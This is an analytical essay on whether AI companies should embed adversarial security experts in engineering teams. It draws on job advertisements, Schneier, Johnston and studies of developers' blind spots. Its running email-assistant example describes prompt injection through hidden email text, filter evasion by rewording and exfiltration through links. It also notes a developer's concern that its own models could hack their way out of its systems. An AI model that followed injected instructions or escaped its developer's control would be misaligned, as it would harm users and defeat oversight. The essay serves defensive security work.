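# Whether AI developers need dedicated adversarial security experts in their engineering teams

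## What adversarial security expertise is and how a developer can obtain it

An adversarial security practitioner's main job is to work out how an intelligent attacker would defeat a system. Companies and governments employ such people, or hire them for a few weeks at a time, to attack their own systems before somebody else does. A security-feature engineer designs and builds protective functions such as logins, encryption or filters. A company can have dozens of security-feature engineers and no adversarial practitioners, though outsiders tend to group both under "security".

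OpenAI and Anthropic hire for both jobs, but where the attackers should work is still an open question. An AI company could put them on the teams that write its software and train its models. It could also rely on better-trained developers, safer tools, outside testers or automated attackers, and it isn't obvious that an attacker on the team would find anything these miss.

### An email assistant and its attackers

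For example, an AI assistant might be able to read a user's email and send messages on the user's behalf. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail or tells the assistant to accept a meeting, it operates the mail program to do so.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. The assistant probably has one, because anyone can send the user an email, and the language model receives the text of that email and the user's own request as one stream of words. A stranger can write, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward every message that contains a password-reset link. If the model follows the instruction, the stranger can take over the user's other accounts. Practitioners call this prompt injection. It is a new case of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate permissions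 on behalf of someone who has none.

A security control is a safeguard in a system or in the way people operate it. A security-feature engineer would give the email assistant a login that lets only the user start a session, permissions that limit the assistant to this one mailbox, and an input filter that blocks emails with phrases typical of injected instructions. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Agent Security* is for this kind of engineer, who designs and implements controls for the company's agents (AI systems that act through tools, as the email assistant does).

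The assistant should have all of these controls, but the stranger's email may still get through. The user has logged in, and the assistant has permission to send mail. The filter catches the phrasings its author thought of, but the attacker can reword the message until one version passes. The assistant then sends the mail even though every control works as specified. A competent developer overlooks this kind of flaw, called a blind spot, because everyone assumes that the design behaves as intended.

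The adversarial practitioner starts from the other end, with a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, what they want, what they can do and where they could get in. For the email assistant it might list a fraudster who wants password-reset links and can send a million emails, a business rival who wants one particular contract and will study the target for weeks, a spammer who has no interest in the user's mail but would love to send from a trusted address, and a former partner who still has a logged-in tablet. Then comes the question of which assumption to break first. Here it is the assumption that the text of an email is material to summarise and never an order. Most of the design rests on it, and an attempt to break it costs the attacker one email. (The habit of asking how a thing could fail goes by the name of the security mindset.)

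Suppose the engineers respond by making the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything. The practitioner then attacks that defense too. A user who approves forty messages a day will probably approve the forty-first without reading it, and an attacker may not need to send mail at all if the assistant's summary can contain a link that sends private text to the attacker when the user clicks it. Much of the job is this back-and-forth. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* describes the same work on products such as Codex, the company's coding agent. The engineer looks for flaws in how application, infrastructure, tools and model interact, proves each one by exploiting it, and then works with the product's engineers to fix it. Applicants should know how to find flaws such as prompt injection and confused deputies.

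A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within agreed limits of time and scope. For example, two testers might have a fortnight and a dummy mailbox, with no permission to touch real accounts, and deliver a list of flaws with the steps to reproduce them. A red team is a group that plays the attacker against its own organisation or a client, usually with an attacker's goal. If that goal is to obtain the finance director's mail, the team might ignore the assistant altogether and talk a help-desk worker into resetting a password. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) calls for "full kill chain" attacks of this sort, which chain several weaknesses together to reach a final objective.

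AI companies also use "red team" for people who test the model itself. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* mostly studies how the company's models could help hackers and whether the safeguards against such use work. That is also adversarial work, but a company could do a lot of it without discovering that its email assistant leaks data.

### What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

A small firm that builds the email assistant on somebody else's model has to protect its users' mail and the assistant's power to send messages. A company that trains its own models has more to protect. A thief can copy the files that hold its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. An attacker can also steal its training data, and one who manages to alter the data may change how the model behaves. The company also holds its users' conversations and documents. Its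 agents have tools, so an attacker who can steer an agent that runs code or sends mail can do harm without stealing anything. *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for job candidates that carries Anthropic's name but is hosted on an outside website, lists model weights, customer data and training datasets as the company's most critical assets.

Model weights matter for safety as well as for their commercial value. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from about early 2025, Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of the research institute RAND argued that a stolen model is unsafe because anyone with access to a model can fairly easily remove many of its safety measures. Their organisations had reviewed the literature, talked to about 30 experts, and identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer, then assessed which attackers could carry out each one.

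Attacks vary widely in the skill and resources they require. Almost anyone can leave infected USB sticks in a company's car park, and a USB cable that takes over the computer it is plugged into costs $180. Getting into a locked laptop in a hotel room takes more skill. Some methods are available only to states. Nevo gave the example of a Chinese law that requires companies with a presence in the country to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the government, which, he said, passes them to its own hackers. RAND sorts defences against these threats into five security levels. Level 3 broadly means security against everyone except states, and level 5 is what a company would need against China. RAND recommends 167 measures across the levels, and a product team would probably struggle to choose well among them alongside its other work.

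A competitor can copy a model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions through its public interface and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and OpenAI's *Security* news page announced on September 30, 2026 that the company had disrupted a coordinated campaign of this kind. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as revised in October 2026, Anthropic also plans to have AI search records of its development work for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this is because the company now has to account for more than theft, including its own models hacking their way out of its systems and attackers who take over its models or others to break in.

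A single expert may not have all the skills a developer needs. Someone who has spent ten years breaking into web services may know little about how models behave under attack, and a specialist in testing models may have no experience of breaking into systems. OpenAI acknowledges this in its red-team advertisement by asking for depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation and only working literacy in the other.

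### Five ways to obtain the attacker's view

- A developer can embed practitioners, which means placing them in a product or research team from design onward and not only at a final review. For the email assistant, this is the colleague who asks at the first meeting why one session has to both read strangers' mail and send messages. Trail of Bits, a security firm, does something close to it in a programme with OpenAI called Patch the Planet, where, as SecurityWeek reports, expert researchers work alongside the maintainers of open-source software, though on projects that are already in wide use.

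- It can train its developers, or appoint security champions, who are developers with extra security training and responsibility who remain developers. Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer* takes this about as far as it can go, since the person in that post is to develop the standards and teaching that let every engineer in the company be a champion.

- It can rely on a central team and on safe defaults: settings in a language, library or platform that prevent a class of vulnerability without each developer having to think of it. A mail library that refuses to write to a new address until the user confirms would be one. The guide to Anthropic's teams describes a Secure Frameworks group that builds such foundations so that other engineers need not become security experts.

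- It can buy independent outside tests from security firms, government institutes or freelance hackers who collect a bounty for each flaw. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits two government testing bodies with materially improving its systems. OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026 that researchers from the firm Cathedral would challenge its defences alongside its own staff.

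- It can use AI systems that search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" in which agents scan code, try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system and write a patch, while people review the consequential changes.

These arrangements can overlap. For example, OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* job involves turning the workflows and intuition of human attackers into tools for AI agents. The automated attacker is therefore initially based on what experts know, and human experts approve or reject its dangerous actions.

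### How OpenAI and Anthropic organise the work

Both companies use several of the five at once, and both employ people to attack their own systems. OpenAI also advertises for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, on a team that tracks and disrupts people who try to compromise its systems or misuse its models. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* runs red-team exercises and penetration tests, according to a job-board summary. Four of the advertisements give both a department and a salary.

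| Role | Department | Main work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive security engineer, agent products (OpenAI) | Security | Breaks into agent products and helps fix them | $347,000–$490,000 plus equity |
| Red team specialist, cyber (OpenAI) | Intelligence & Investigations | Tests models' hacking ability and the safeguards on it | $198,000–$320,000 plus equity |
| Application security engineer (Anthropic) | Security | Leads threat modelling and design reviews, runs the bug bounty | $300,000–$405,000 |
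| Red team engineer (Anthropic) | Safeguards | Attacks products as a fraudster or other abuser would | $320,000–$405,000 |

All four people would belong to a central department and work with the product teams from there. Anthropic's application security engineers still work with developers from initial design, so the company gets part of the benefit of embedding without moving them into product teams. The closest role to an embedded attacker may be OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents*, a job for someone with experience of capable hacking groups who would write software and coordinate engineers across several teams.

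Job advertisements describe the staff a company wants, but not how many such people it employs or whether anybody listens to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) relays what five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters. They said that employees had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments for testing models. OpenAI replied that its internal tools now receive regular reviews.

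When the pressure rose in 2026, both companies moved many non-security staff onto security work. Anthropic temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people from its security, product and research staff for a sprint across more than 100 service areas, and reports that they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. This is weak evidence for relying on ordinary developers with good tools, because OpenAI was still gathering its existing findings into a shared backlog at that stage, and many of the 53 were probably flaws that had already been found but not fixed. An in-house adversarial expert is little help with those flaws without the standing to get them fixed.

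### What it means to need an embedded expert

A developer needs an embedded expert only if the other four arrangements, at similar cost, would leave serious flaws in place. A serious flaw here is one that would let an attacker take or misuse the developer's model weights, training data, user data or the tools its agents use.

This test is deliberately demanding. An embedded practitioner who finds twenty vulnerabilities in the email assistant has been useful, but the developer did not need the practitioner if a two-week penetration test before launch would have found the same twenty. Most evidence that experts find flaws shows only that they are useful, because nobody compared their results with those of an alternative.

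The test should include cost because the alternatives compete for the same money. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has raised its bounties to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, so its offensive security engineer's annual salary is about as much as two or three of the largest rewards. OpenAI pays that salary even if the engineer finds nothing, whereas it pays a bounty only when someone finds a flaw. If an embedded expert also slows the team down, the company loses engineering time on top of the salary. According to EconoTimes, Reuters' sources said that added controls could take engineering time.

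The answer also depends on the developer. A ten-person team building the email assistant on a rented model has no weights to lose, and a carefully written mail library plus an outside security test may well be the best use of its budget. A company whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants faces a greater risk, because the service could steal them through even a few flaws that the cheaper arrangements miss.

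If embedding security experts has an advantage, it should help more with design flaws than with coding errors. Automated scanners and outside testers can find a coding error late in development, and an engineer can still fix it in an afternoon. But if a tester reports two weeks before launch that the assistant should never have been able to both read mail from strangers and send messages, the flaw is real and the product already depends on that combination.

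## How people who anticipate attackers differ from people who build security features

If an embedded expert notices design flaws that the rest of the team misses, it is probably because the expert looks at designs differently. The usual argument for this starts from the difference between accidents and attacks.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers have good methods for dealing with accidents. Suppose a company keeps a full copy of its users' mail on each of three disks, and each disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three disks fail in the same month is one in a million, a risk the company can accept. But the extra copies don't protect the mail from a thief with an administrator's password, who can erase all three in a few minutes.

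Testing with ordinary messages leaves a similar gap. If engineers run the email assistant on a million ordinary messages and it never leaks anything, they have learned that such messages hardly ever cause leaks. But fraudsters will write a message unlike any the engineers tested.

This is why a list of working controls, like the email assistant's, doesn't establish that a system is secure. Somebody has to look for attack routes that none of the controls cover, and rechecking the list won't reveal them.

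Roger Johnston discussed this difference in physical security in *Effective Vulnerability Assessments* (2004), after his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had assessed hundreds of devices and systems. He points out that an adversary can succeed with one vulnerability or a handful, while the people in charge of security have to understand and manage all of them. He also objects to the common risk management practice of assigning a probability to each unwelcome event and multiplying the probabilities.

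In the email assistant, only the filter stands in the way of an email with a hidden instruction. If the login, the permissions and the filter each stop 90% of attacks, the chance of such an email getting through is therefore one in ten, rather than the one in a thousand it would be if it had to get past all three. If each rewording also has a 10% chance, an attacker who tries twenty versions has about an 88% chance that at least one gets through. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, so it understates the risk if the attacker can see which versions failed.

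In *Physical Security Maxims*, Johnston (2008) writes that engineers "think nature is the adversary, not people" and expect systems to fail at random. Another maxim is that people who don't want to fix a vulnerability often cite their many layers of security as an excuse. Johnston calls the list tongue-in-cheek but also "essentially correct 80-90% of the time", a figure that is not a measurement.

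### The habit of looking for misuse

The best-known description of people who anticipate attackers is *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In it, he recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The children's kit came without ants, but it included a card for the buyer to fill in with an address, where the company would mail them. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

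His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint his own SmartWater on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. The product still works in this attack, since the identifier is unique, the records correctly link it to Schneier, and the police read it correctly. The flaw is the assumption that people only paint things they own. The inventors may never have written that assumption down, because to them it was what the product was for. The email assistant's designers are in the same position when they assume that the text of an email is there for the assistant to summarise.

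Schneier concludes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how someone could make them fail. He thinks the second habit doesn't come naturally to engineers, and that its absence explains a lot of the bad security in voting machines, payment cards, medical devices and internet protocols. These examples make the idea clear, but they are weak evidence of how rare the habit is, because problems that engineers catch and fix during design usually go unreported.

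Schneier suspects that the security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. If he's right, a company should look for people who already have it, and many security champions will be developers who know more about security than their colleagues but still don't anticipate attacks.

However, the same essay describes an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach this way of thinking. His students wrote security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights, smart pill boxes and safe deposit boxes. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier thinks that teaching designers to think this way would make future systems a lot more secure, which is an argument for training developers at least as much as for hiring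 specialists. The student's review doesn't prove that the skill can be taught, since someone who signs up for a security course may already think this way.

A developer who can both build software and attack it may not be able to do both on the same day. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded his own company and handled its security himself, commented under Schneier's essay that trying to do so gave him a headache and never worked. This is only one person's experience, but if it is common, a security champion needs whole days set aside for attacking software, and one who spends every day on features is mostly working as an ordinary developer.

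### Assessors who want to find flaws

Schneier attributes the difference to what people notice. Johnston puts more weight on what they want to find, which he illustrates by comparing three ways of checking a site's security.

In a security survey, someone walks around a site with a checklist. This catches a hole in the fence or a sleeping guard, but people tend to stop thinking once they've completed the checklist. Risk managers list assets, threats and safeguards and give them priorities or probabilities. In Johnston's experience, they concentrate on past incidents and on threats for which they already have safeguards, and they pick new safeguards from a standard list. They also desperately want there to be no problem, so they often see the site as secure. In a vulnerability assessment, the assessors pretend to be criminals and try to demonstrate the weaknesses they think of. Johnston, an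 assessor himself, writes that assessors find problems because they want to find them.

A survey of the email assistant would confirm that the login and the filter are switched on. A risk review might rate malicious email as a medium risk because it hasn't caused an incident yet, and record the filter as the safeguard. An assessor would write a malicious email and try it on the assistant.

Johnston therefore wants assessors who are independent, imaginative and inclined to find fault. He considers an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities useless, and says the client should reject it and have different people redo it. He reasons that undiscovered vulnerabilities always exist, so the assessor must have failed to find them.

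Rejecting every clean report seems too strict. Assessors will learn to put something in, and a list of trivial flaws isn't much more useful than a clean report. The rule also gives a good design no way to earn a better result than a bad one. Johnston's own advice on reports would help distinguish them, because he asks assessors to state the cost, time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge that each attack requires. Two products with one known flaw each are not equally secure if a teenager can exploit the first in ten minutes and the second takes a team of specialists six months. An AI developer could judge its own attackers this way, by whether the easiest attack they can still find gets harder from year to year.

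Johnston's advice partly supports embedding security experts in engineering teams and partly opposes it. He prefers outside professionals to insiders, and he doesn't want anyone who developed or promotes a product to assess it. This favours outside testers, because a practitioner who has spent a year on the email assistant's team has friends there, wants the product to launch, and may have approved the design that now needs attacking.

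But Johnston also wants assessments throughout the design process, starting at the earliest stage, because late changes are hard for political and psychological reasons as well as technical ones. He reports that an assessment spread over a long period at low effort usually beats a short one at full effort, even when the total hours are the same. Two testers working full time for two weeks put in about 160 hours. If Johnston is right, one person who spent those hours thinking about the email assistant, at about three hours a week for a year, would usually do better.

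Johnston gives no figures for this comparison, which draws on 15 years of his team's experience, mainly with physical security. He claims only that it may apply to other kinds of security, but his reason, that people need time to ponder a system and experiment with it, seems to apply to software as much as to locks. A developer could try to get both benefits by having a practitioner work beside the product team while someone outside the team decides their pay and promotion. The central security departments at OpenAI and Anthropic provide that separate management, though a practitioner there who covers a dozen products may not get the three hours a week.

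For organisations that can't use outsiders, Johnston recommends employees from outside the security department, especially troublemakers, loophole-finders, hackers and smart alecks. He thinks they may spot weaknesses that security staff have stopped seeing. This counts against the view that a developer needs a dedicated expert. A ten-person firm that employs one such person and lets them spend some time attacking the product may have much of what it needs.

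### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a design contains 100 flaws, and the development team finds 70 of them. The company then brings in a second reviewer who, working alone, would also have found 70. If the reviewer misses flaws independently of the team, the reviewer misses 30% of the 30 that the team left, and 9 remain. If the reviewer makes the same assumptions as the team, the reviewer finds the same 70, and 30 remain, even though the company is now more confident in the design.

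In general, the number of flaws left is:

total flaws × P(team misses a flaw) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the team missed it)

Only the last term depends on the reviewer. The reviewer's overall success rate can be a very poor guide to that term, as a few made-up cases show.

| Second reviewer | Finds, out of all 100 | Finds, out of the 30 the team missed | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same assumptions as the team | 70 | 0 | 30 |
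| Finds the same obvious flaws, and some of the hard ones | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Misses flaws independently of the team | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Finds fewer flaws, but looks where the team doesn't | 40 | 25 | 5 |

Of the four reviewers, the one who finds only 40 flaws scores lowest on a standard test but is the best one to hire. An expert is therefore valuable to the team for finding flaws that the other members miss.

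The case with 18 flaws left is probably more realistic than the one with 9. Suppose 50 of the flaws are so obvious that everybody finds them, and the team and the reviewer each find 40% of the other 50. Each still finds 70 in total, but the chance that both miss a hard flaw is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which leaves 18. Neither has influenced the other and they share no assumptions, but the reviewer does worse on the flaws the team missed because those flaws are harder than average.

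A count of flaws also doesn't show which ones attackers are likely to find, and an attacker needs only one. A flaw that no attacker would think of does little harm, so the company most wants to remove the flaws that its team misses and attackers find. This is perhaps the best argument for having someone on the team who attacks systems for a living. Such a person has read what attackers read and used their tools, so they are likely to look where attackers look.

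But in this calculation, an outside tester or an automated scanner would do just as well as an embedded expert if their misses differed from the team's by the same amount. Unlike an outsider, an embedded expert may also pick up the team's assumptions after a year of meetings, and will then miss more of what the team misses.

### What practitioners say about their own work

The essays by Schneier and Johnston are each one man's account. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset, which the researchers had drawn from earlier writing. From the interviews they identified three connected aspects:

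- Monitoring is watching for anomalies that might matter for security. A practitioner who tries out the email assistant might notice that one summary contains an odd phrase that isn't in the visible text of the email.

- Investigating is looking into an anomaly to see whether there is a flaw behind it. The practitioner would send herself emails with hidden text until she was sure that the assistant follows instructions from strangers.

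- Evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in a larger context. It matters a lot here because the assistant can send mail, and it would matter much less if the assistant could only sort messages into folders.

Schneier's stories are nearly all about monitoring. He describes people who can't enter a shop without noticing how they might shoplift, and says that "they just can't help it". A company that hired for this alone might get someone who raises the alarm about everything, and developers would soon stop listening. Developers need someone who can also tell them which alarms to worry about. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the three aspects develop in different ways, so a single training course is unlikely to produce all of them.

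The participants mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they described downsides that earlier writers hadn't mentioned, including pressure on their mental health, damage to personal relationships and tension at work. The tension at work matters most for embedding security experts in engineering teams, because an embedded practitioner has to give colleagues unwelcome news about their work every week, rather than once as an outside tester does.

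Some readers who replied to Schneier had met this reaction. One wrote that people sometimes object to the analysis, saying that only a criminal would think that way, when they should object to the poor security. Another had worked for a firm that controlled the heating of public buildings through a computer that anyone could dial into without a password. He told his boss that a caller could switch off the alarms on a school boiler, shut the pressure valves and start it up. Despite his nagging, the boss did nothing until the release of *WarGames*, a film about teenagers who dial into a military computer, and then introduced a new procedure. The anecdote is anonymous and can't be checked, but it illustrates how a company can employ the right person and get no benefit for years.

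The interviews by Schoenmakers and colleagues can't show that the mindset is real or that it works. All 21 participants had identified themselves as having it, so the interviews describe how such people see themselves. The study also had no comparison group. A careful developer with no interest in security might well say that they notice odd behaviour, look into it and decide whether it matters, since that also describes debugging.

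In 2018 another group of researchers interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers to compare the two groups. Testers look for flaws before a product's release, and hackers look for them afterwards, often for bounties. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, which the researchers attributed largely to experience and the security knowledge that comes with it.

This study also relies on what people said about their work, and testers aren't the same as security-feature engineers. But if the finding is right, a tester who encountered as many vulnerabilities as a hacker does would presumably become about as good at finding them. This suggests training can help, but only up to a point, because a developer who spends most of the week on features will encounter far fewer vulnerabilities than someone who looks for them all day. The finding supports having a dedicated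 job more than searching for a special type of person. It also suggests that embedding, at its best, might combine a hacker's experience with a tester's early access to the product and its developers.

### Whether there is a security mindset at all

Several engineers who read Schneier's essay thought he had been unfair to them. They said good engineers think about failure constantly, and one gave the example of a bolt that holds together two expensive castings. A lazy engineer specifies the strongest bolt available, while a good one may choose a weaker bolt so that it breaks under too much stress and the castings survive.

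Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that most engineers study unintelligent failures, such as a flood softening the soil under a building or lightning striking a power line, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. This seems right, and it puts the distinction better than Schneier does. The engineer with the bolt has thought hard about failure, but has no reason to ask who might profit from swapping the bolt for a weaker one.

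Cahalan conceded that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than malicious misuse. That's true of a lot of software, but much less true of an email assistant, which any stranger can write to for free.

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that the security mindset is a single attitude. Schoenmakers and colleagues themselves note that it has no common definition. One of Schneier's critics said that police officers, intelligence analysts and accountants all look for weaknesses in their own fields, and that security people enjoy the idea of a special mindset because it makes them feel unique. Perhaps the security mindset is a mixture of curiosity, suspicion, technical knowledge and years of practice, in proportions that vary between practitioners.

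There may well be no single security mindset, but the case for employing an expert doesn't depend on one. It requires only that people who attack systems for a living miss different flaws from people who build them, and a mixture of knowledge and practice could produce that difference as easily as a single trait could. Experiments on programmers test this better than interviews do. The lack of a single mindset would matter more in hiring, because asking candidates how they would rob the building would then mostly test whether they enjoy such questions. Johnston's advice to look for a record of finding and demonstrating vulnerabilities is safer.

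### Finding holes and designing a secure system

Other critics accept that some people are very good at finding holes but deny that this makes anything secure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued this in two 2017 posts. According to the summary in *Security Mindset* (abramdemski, 2022), a team could patch flaws forever and still find more. The firewall designer Marcus Ranum had earlier made a similar complaint about the routine of penetrating a system and patching it.

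For example, the email assistant's team adds a filter that blocks the phrase "forward this message", so the attacker writes it in French. When the team blocks the French version too, the attacker puts spaces between the letters. Each patch blocks the wording it targets, but the assistant remains about as easy to attack as before.

Yudkowsky thinks a secure system requires a strong positive argument that it is secure. The argument's conclusion should be a guarantee worth having. It should make as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, because every assumption is another chance to be wrong. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 60% chance that all ten hold. With three assumptions at 99% each, the chance is 97%.

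For the email assistant, the team might split the program in two. One part reads strangers' mail but can only display a summary. The other part can send mail but sees only what the user types. If the separation holds, no email from a stranger can make the assistant send anything. An engineer who builds security features could easily come up with this design, while someone very good at getting past filters might never think of it. abramdemski says that building arguments that a design is secure takes a different mindset from finding holes. A company that hires only attackers may therefore find many holes but have nobody who can redesign the system to prevent them.

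Still, someone has to look for flaws in the argument. The two-part design guarantees that a stranger's email can't make the assistant send mail, but private text can still get out if the user clicks a link in the summary. Its designers may miss this because they considered only what the assistant could do, not what the user could do. A practitioner who points this out helps more than one who adds a phrase to the filter's list, because the designers can then ban links from summaries and close that route for every email.

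Yudkowsky's and Ranum's criticism therefore applies to a company whose team only patches the flaws its security practitioner finds, and an outside tester could probably find those flaws for less money. If the team uses the findings to change the design, the practitioner has to be there while the design can still change, which is a much better reason for embedding one than the number of flaws found.

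### Security thinking and machine learning

Quintin Pope, in an essay objecting to Yudkowsky's pessimism about advanced AI, claims with some justification that security thinking transfers poorly to machine learning. Most security experts learned their trade on software that follows explicit rules, where one wrong line can expose a whole system and correcting that line fixes the problem. A language model has no such line, so when engineers train it to ignore one hidden instruction, they also change its response to many others, and they have to measure the result because they can't read it off the code. Models also produce strange outputs all the time without any attacker, so a practitioner who treats each one as a breach will waste a lot of people's time.

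However, Pope's dispute with Yudkowsky is about whether advanced AI will be catastrophic, and in ordinary training there may be no opponent who searches for the weak point. The email assistant already has opponents, who choose their messages according to how the model responds. The difference between accidents and attacks applies to them whether the program contains explicit rules or a neural network. It is also no longer so clear that opponents come only from outside, since Anthropic now plans for the possibility that its own models will hack their way out of its systems.

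Pope's claim matters more for choosing an expert. A conventional security practitioner will probably recognize that an email's text is dangerous, but may then ask for a fix that works on code, such as a rule for each known attack. A sensible interview would have candidates attack a model and then explain what they would change about the product so that the same attack no longer mattered.

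## Experiments on what programmers miss

Experiments are better than interviews for testing whether attackers and developers miss different flaws. Researchers plant the flaws or make contestants prove them, so they know fairly well what there is to find. The best-known experiments haven't compared professional attackers with developers on equal terms, but they do test why developers miss flaws. A developer may lack skill, may not be paying attention to security, may gain nothing by finding a flaw, or may not know the system well enough.

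### Puzzles with a hidden flaw

Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, showed 109 developers short pieces of Java code and asked what the code would do. One piece, from a web application, sets the date on the server. It takes the new date as text, puts the word DATE in front, and passes the whole line to Windows to run as a command. The developer then picks one of five statements about what happens if somebody supplies any text they like. The wrong options include that the application will crash and that the code can't change the date. The right answer is that the code might do more than change the date, because nothing checks that the text is a date. A caller can type a date followed by a second command, and the server will run both.

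The code works for every real date, so testing it with dates won't reveal the problem. The email assistant has the same kind of flaw, because in both cases a stranger's text ends up as an instruction.

The "API" in the title is a set of ready-made functions that programmers use without reading the code inside them. The blind spot is a wrong assumption about one of those functions, here the one that passes a line to Windows. Each developer received six puzzles, four with a blind spot and two without. The researchers told them the study was about how developers reason about code, and didn't mention security. The developers solved 46% of the ordinary puzzles and 29% of the puzzles with a blind spot.

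Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 other developers and new puzzles in Python. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2023), they report a wider gap, with 74% for ordinary puzzles and 36% for those with a blind spot. In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (2026), Ivory, Towse and colleagues then gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelancers hired through Upwork. They preregistered the study, recording their design and predictions before collecting the data.

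| Study | Developers | Language | Puzzles each, with and without a blind spot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | 109 | Java | 4 and 2 | 0.44 |
| Brun and colleagues | 129 | Python | 4 and 2 | 0.17 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 37 | Python | 6 and 2 | 0.28 |

The odds of solving a puzzle are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 74% success rate gives odds of about 2.8, and a 36% success rate gives odds of about 0.56. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.2, where 1 would mean that blind spots made no difference. The 0.17 in the table comes from a model that also allows for differences between developers.

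The studies compare puzzles that have a blind spot with different puzzles that don't, so part of the gap may exist because the ordinary puzzles were easier. Oliveira and colleagues guarded against this fairly well, since six of their eight ordinary puzzles use functions that also appear in the blind-spot puzzles. Ivory and colleagues had only two ordinary puzzles. If those two happened to be easy, they could produce the same result, and adding more freelancers would not correct it.

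The gap also changed inconsistently with code complexity, growing in Java but shrinking in Python. Brun and colleagues suspect that simple Python code makes developers careless, but only three of their 22 puzzles were highly complex, so the pattern may come from those particular puzzles. I wouldn't rely on it. The main gap is more believable because it appeared with two separate sets of puzzles in two languages.

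Developers also didn't seem to sense that anything was wrong. In the Java study, they rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-point scale, and the average was only 0.11 points lower for puzzles with a blind spot, which could easily be chance. A central security team that helps only when asked won't hear about these flaws, because developers who are confident in a flawed design won't ask for help. Someone has to check the design without being asked, which could be an embedded practitioner or a central team that reviews every design.

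### Why experience didn't help

Experienced developers didn't do detectably better on the blind-spot puzzles in any of the three studies, as they should have if lack of skill were the problem. Brun and colleagues found that professionals with many years of experience made these mistakes as often as relative novices. Ivory and colleagues also asked the freelancers about their cybersecurity knowledge and experience, and found no effect of either.

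If neither experience nor security knowledge helps people find flaws, a company that hires an offensive security engineer may be wasting its money.

But the participants were programmers, and the researchers mostly measured how long they had programmed and how well they knew the language and common technologies. Someone who has built online shops for 15 years has spent that time practising how to make things work. None of the three studies recruited a group of people who break into systems for a living, so they can't show how such a group would do. The result instead counts against treating a senior developer's check of all the code as a security review, as Brun and colleagues themselves conclude.

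Only Ivory and colleagues tested security knowledge, so the evidence on it is much thinner than the evidence on experience. With 37 participants, their study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.45, which is strong for this kind of research, and would usually miss much weaker ones. The researchers chose the sample size to test the effect of blind spots and say it is too small for some of their other questions. They had also turned away 89 of 126 applicants, some for lack of suitable experience, and a narrower range of skill makes the effects of skill harder to detect.

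The researchers tried to make up for the small sample by simulating 740 more participants, and estimated that a study would need about 1,500 people to detect an effect of cybersecurity experience. However, they simulated these participants by adding random noise to the real participants' answers, so if the 37 freelancers were unusual, the simulated participants would be unusual in the same way.

Some freelancers may also have used ChatGPT, as Ivory and colleagues suspect. The researchers gave them short trick questions that most people get wrong, such as one about the price of a bat and a ball. On the main test, 78% of the freelancers answered all three questions correctly, compared with 17% of people in the original research. ChatGPT solved six of the seven questions the researchers tried on it. If some freelancers also used it on the code puzzles, their answers partly measure ChatGPT's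 abilities in late 2023, and differences in their own knowledge would be harder to detect.

Even a real null result would be hard to apply to security experts, because the researchers didn't mention security to participants, whereas a practitioner whose job is to attack the code is already thinking about it. A programmer can know that untrusted input is dangerous and still not think of it when asked what a piece of code does. Ivory and colleagues think such blind spots occur because people rely on quick intuition until something prompts them to reason carefully, and knowledge alone doesn't prompt them. This would explain why knowledge didn't help, but it is still a guess, since their tests of thinking style were mostly inconclusive.

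The puzzle format also leaves out most of a practitioner's work. Each puzzle fits on one screen, lists the right answer among the options, and contains a trap already well known from vulnerability databases or programmers' forums. A scanner can flag many of these traps. A puzzle this small couldn't cover a decision such as whether to let one session both read mail from strangers and send messages.

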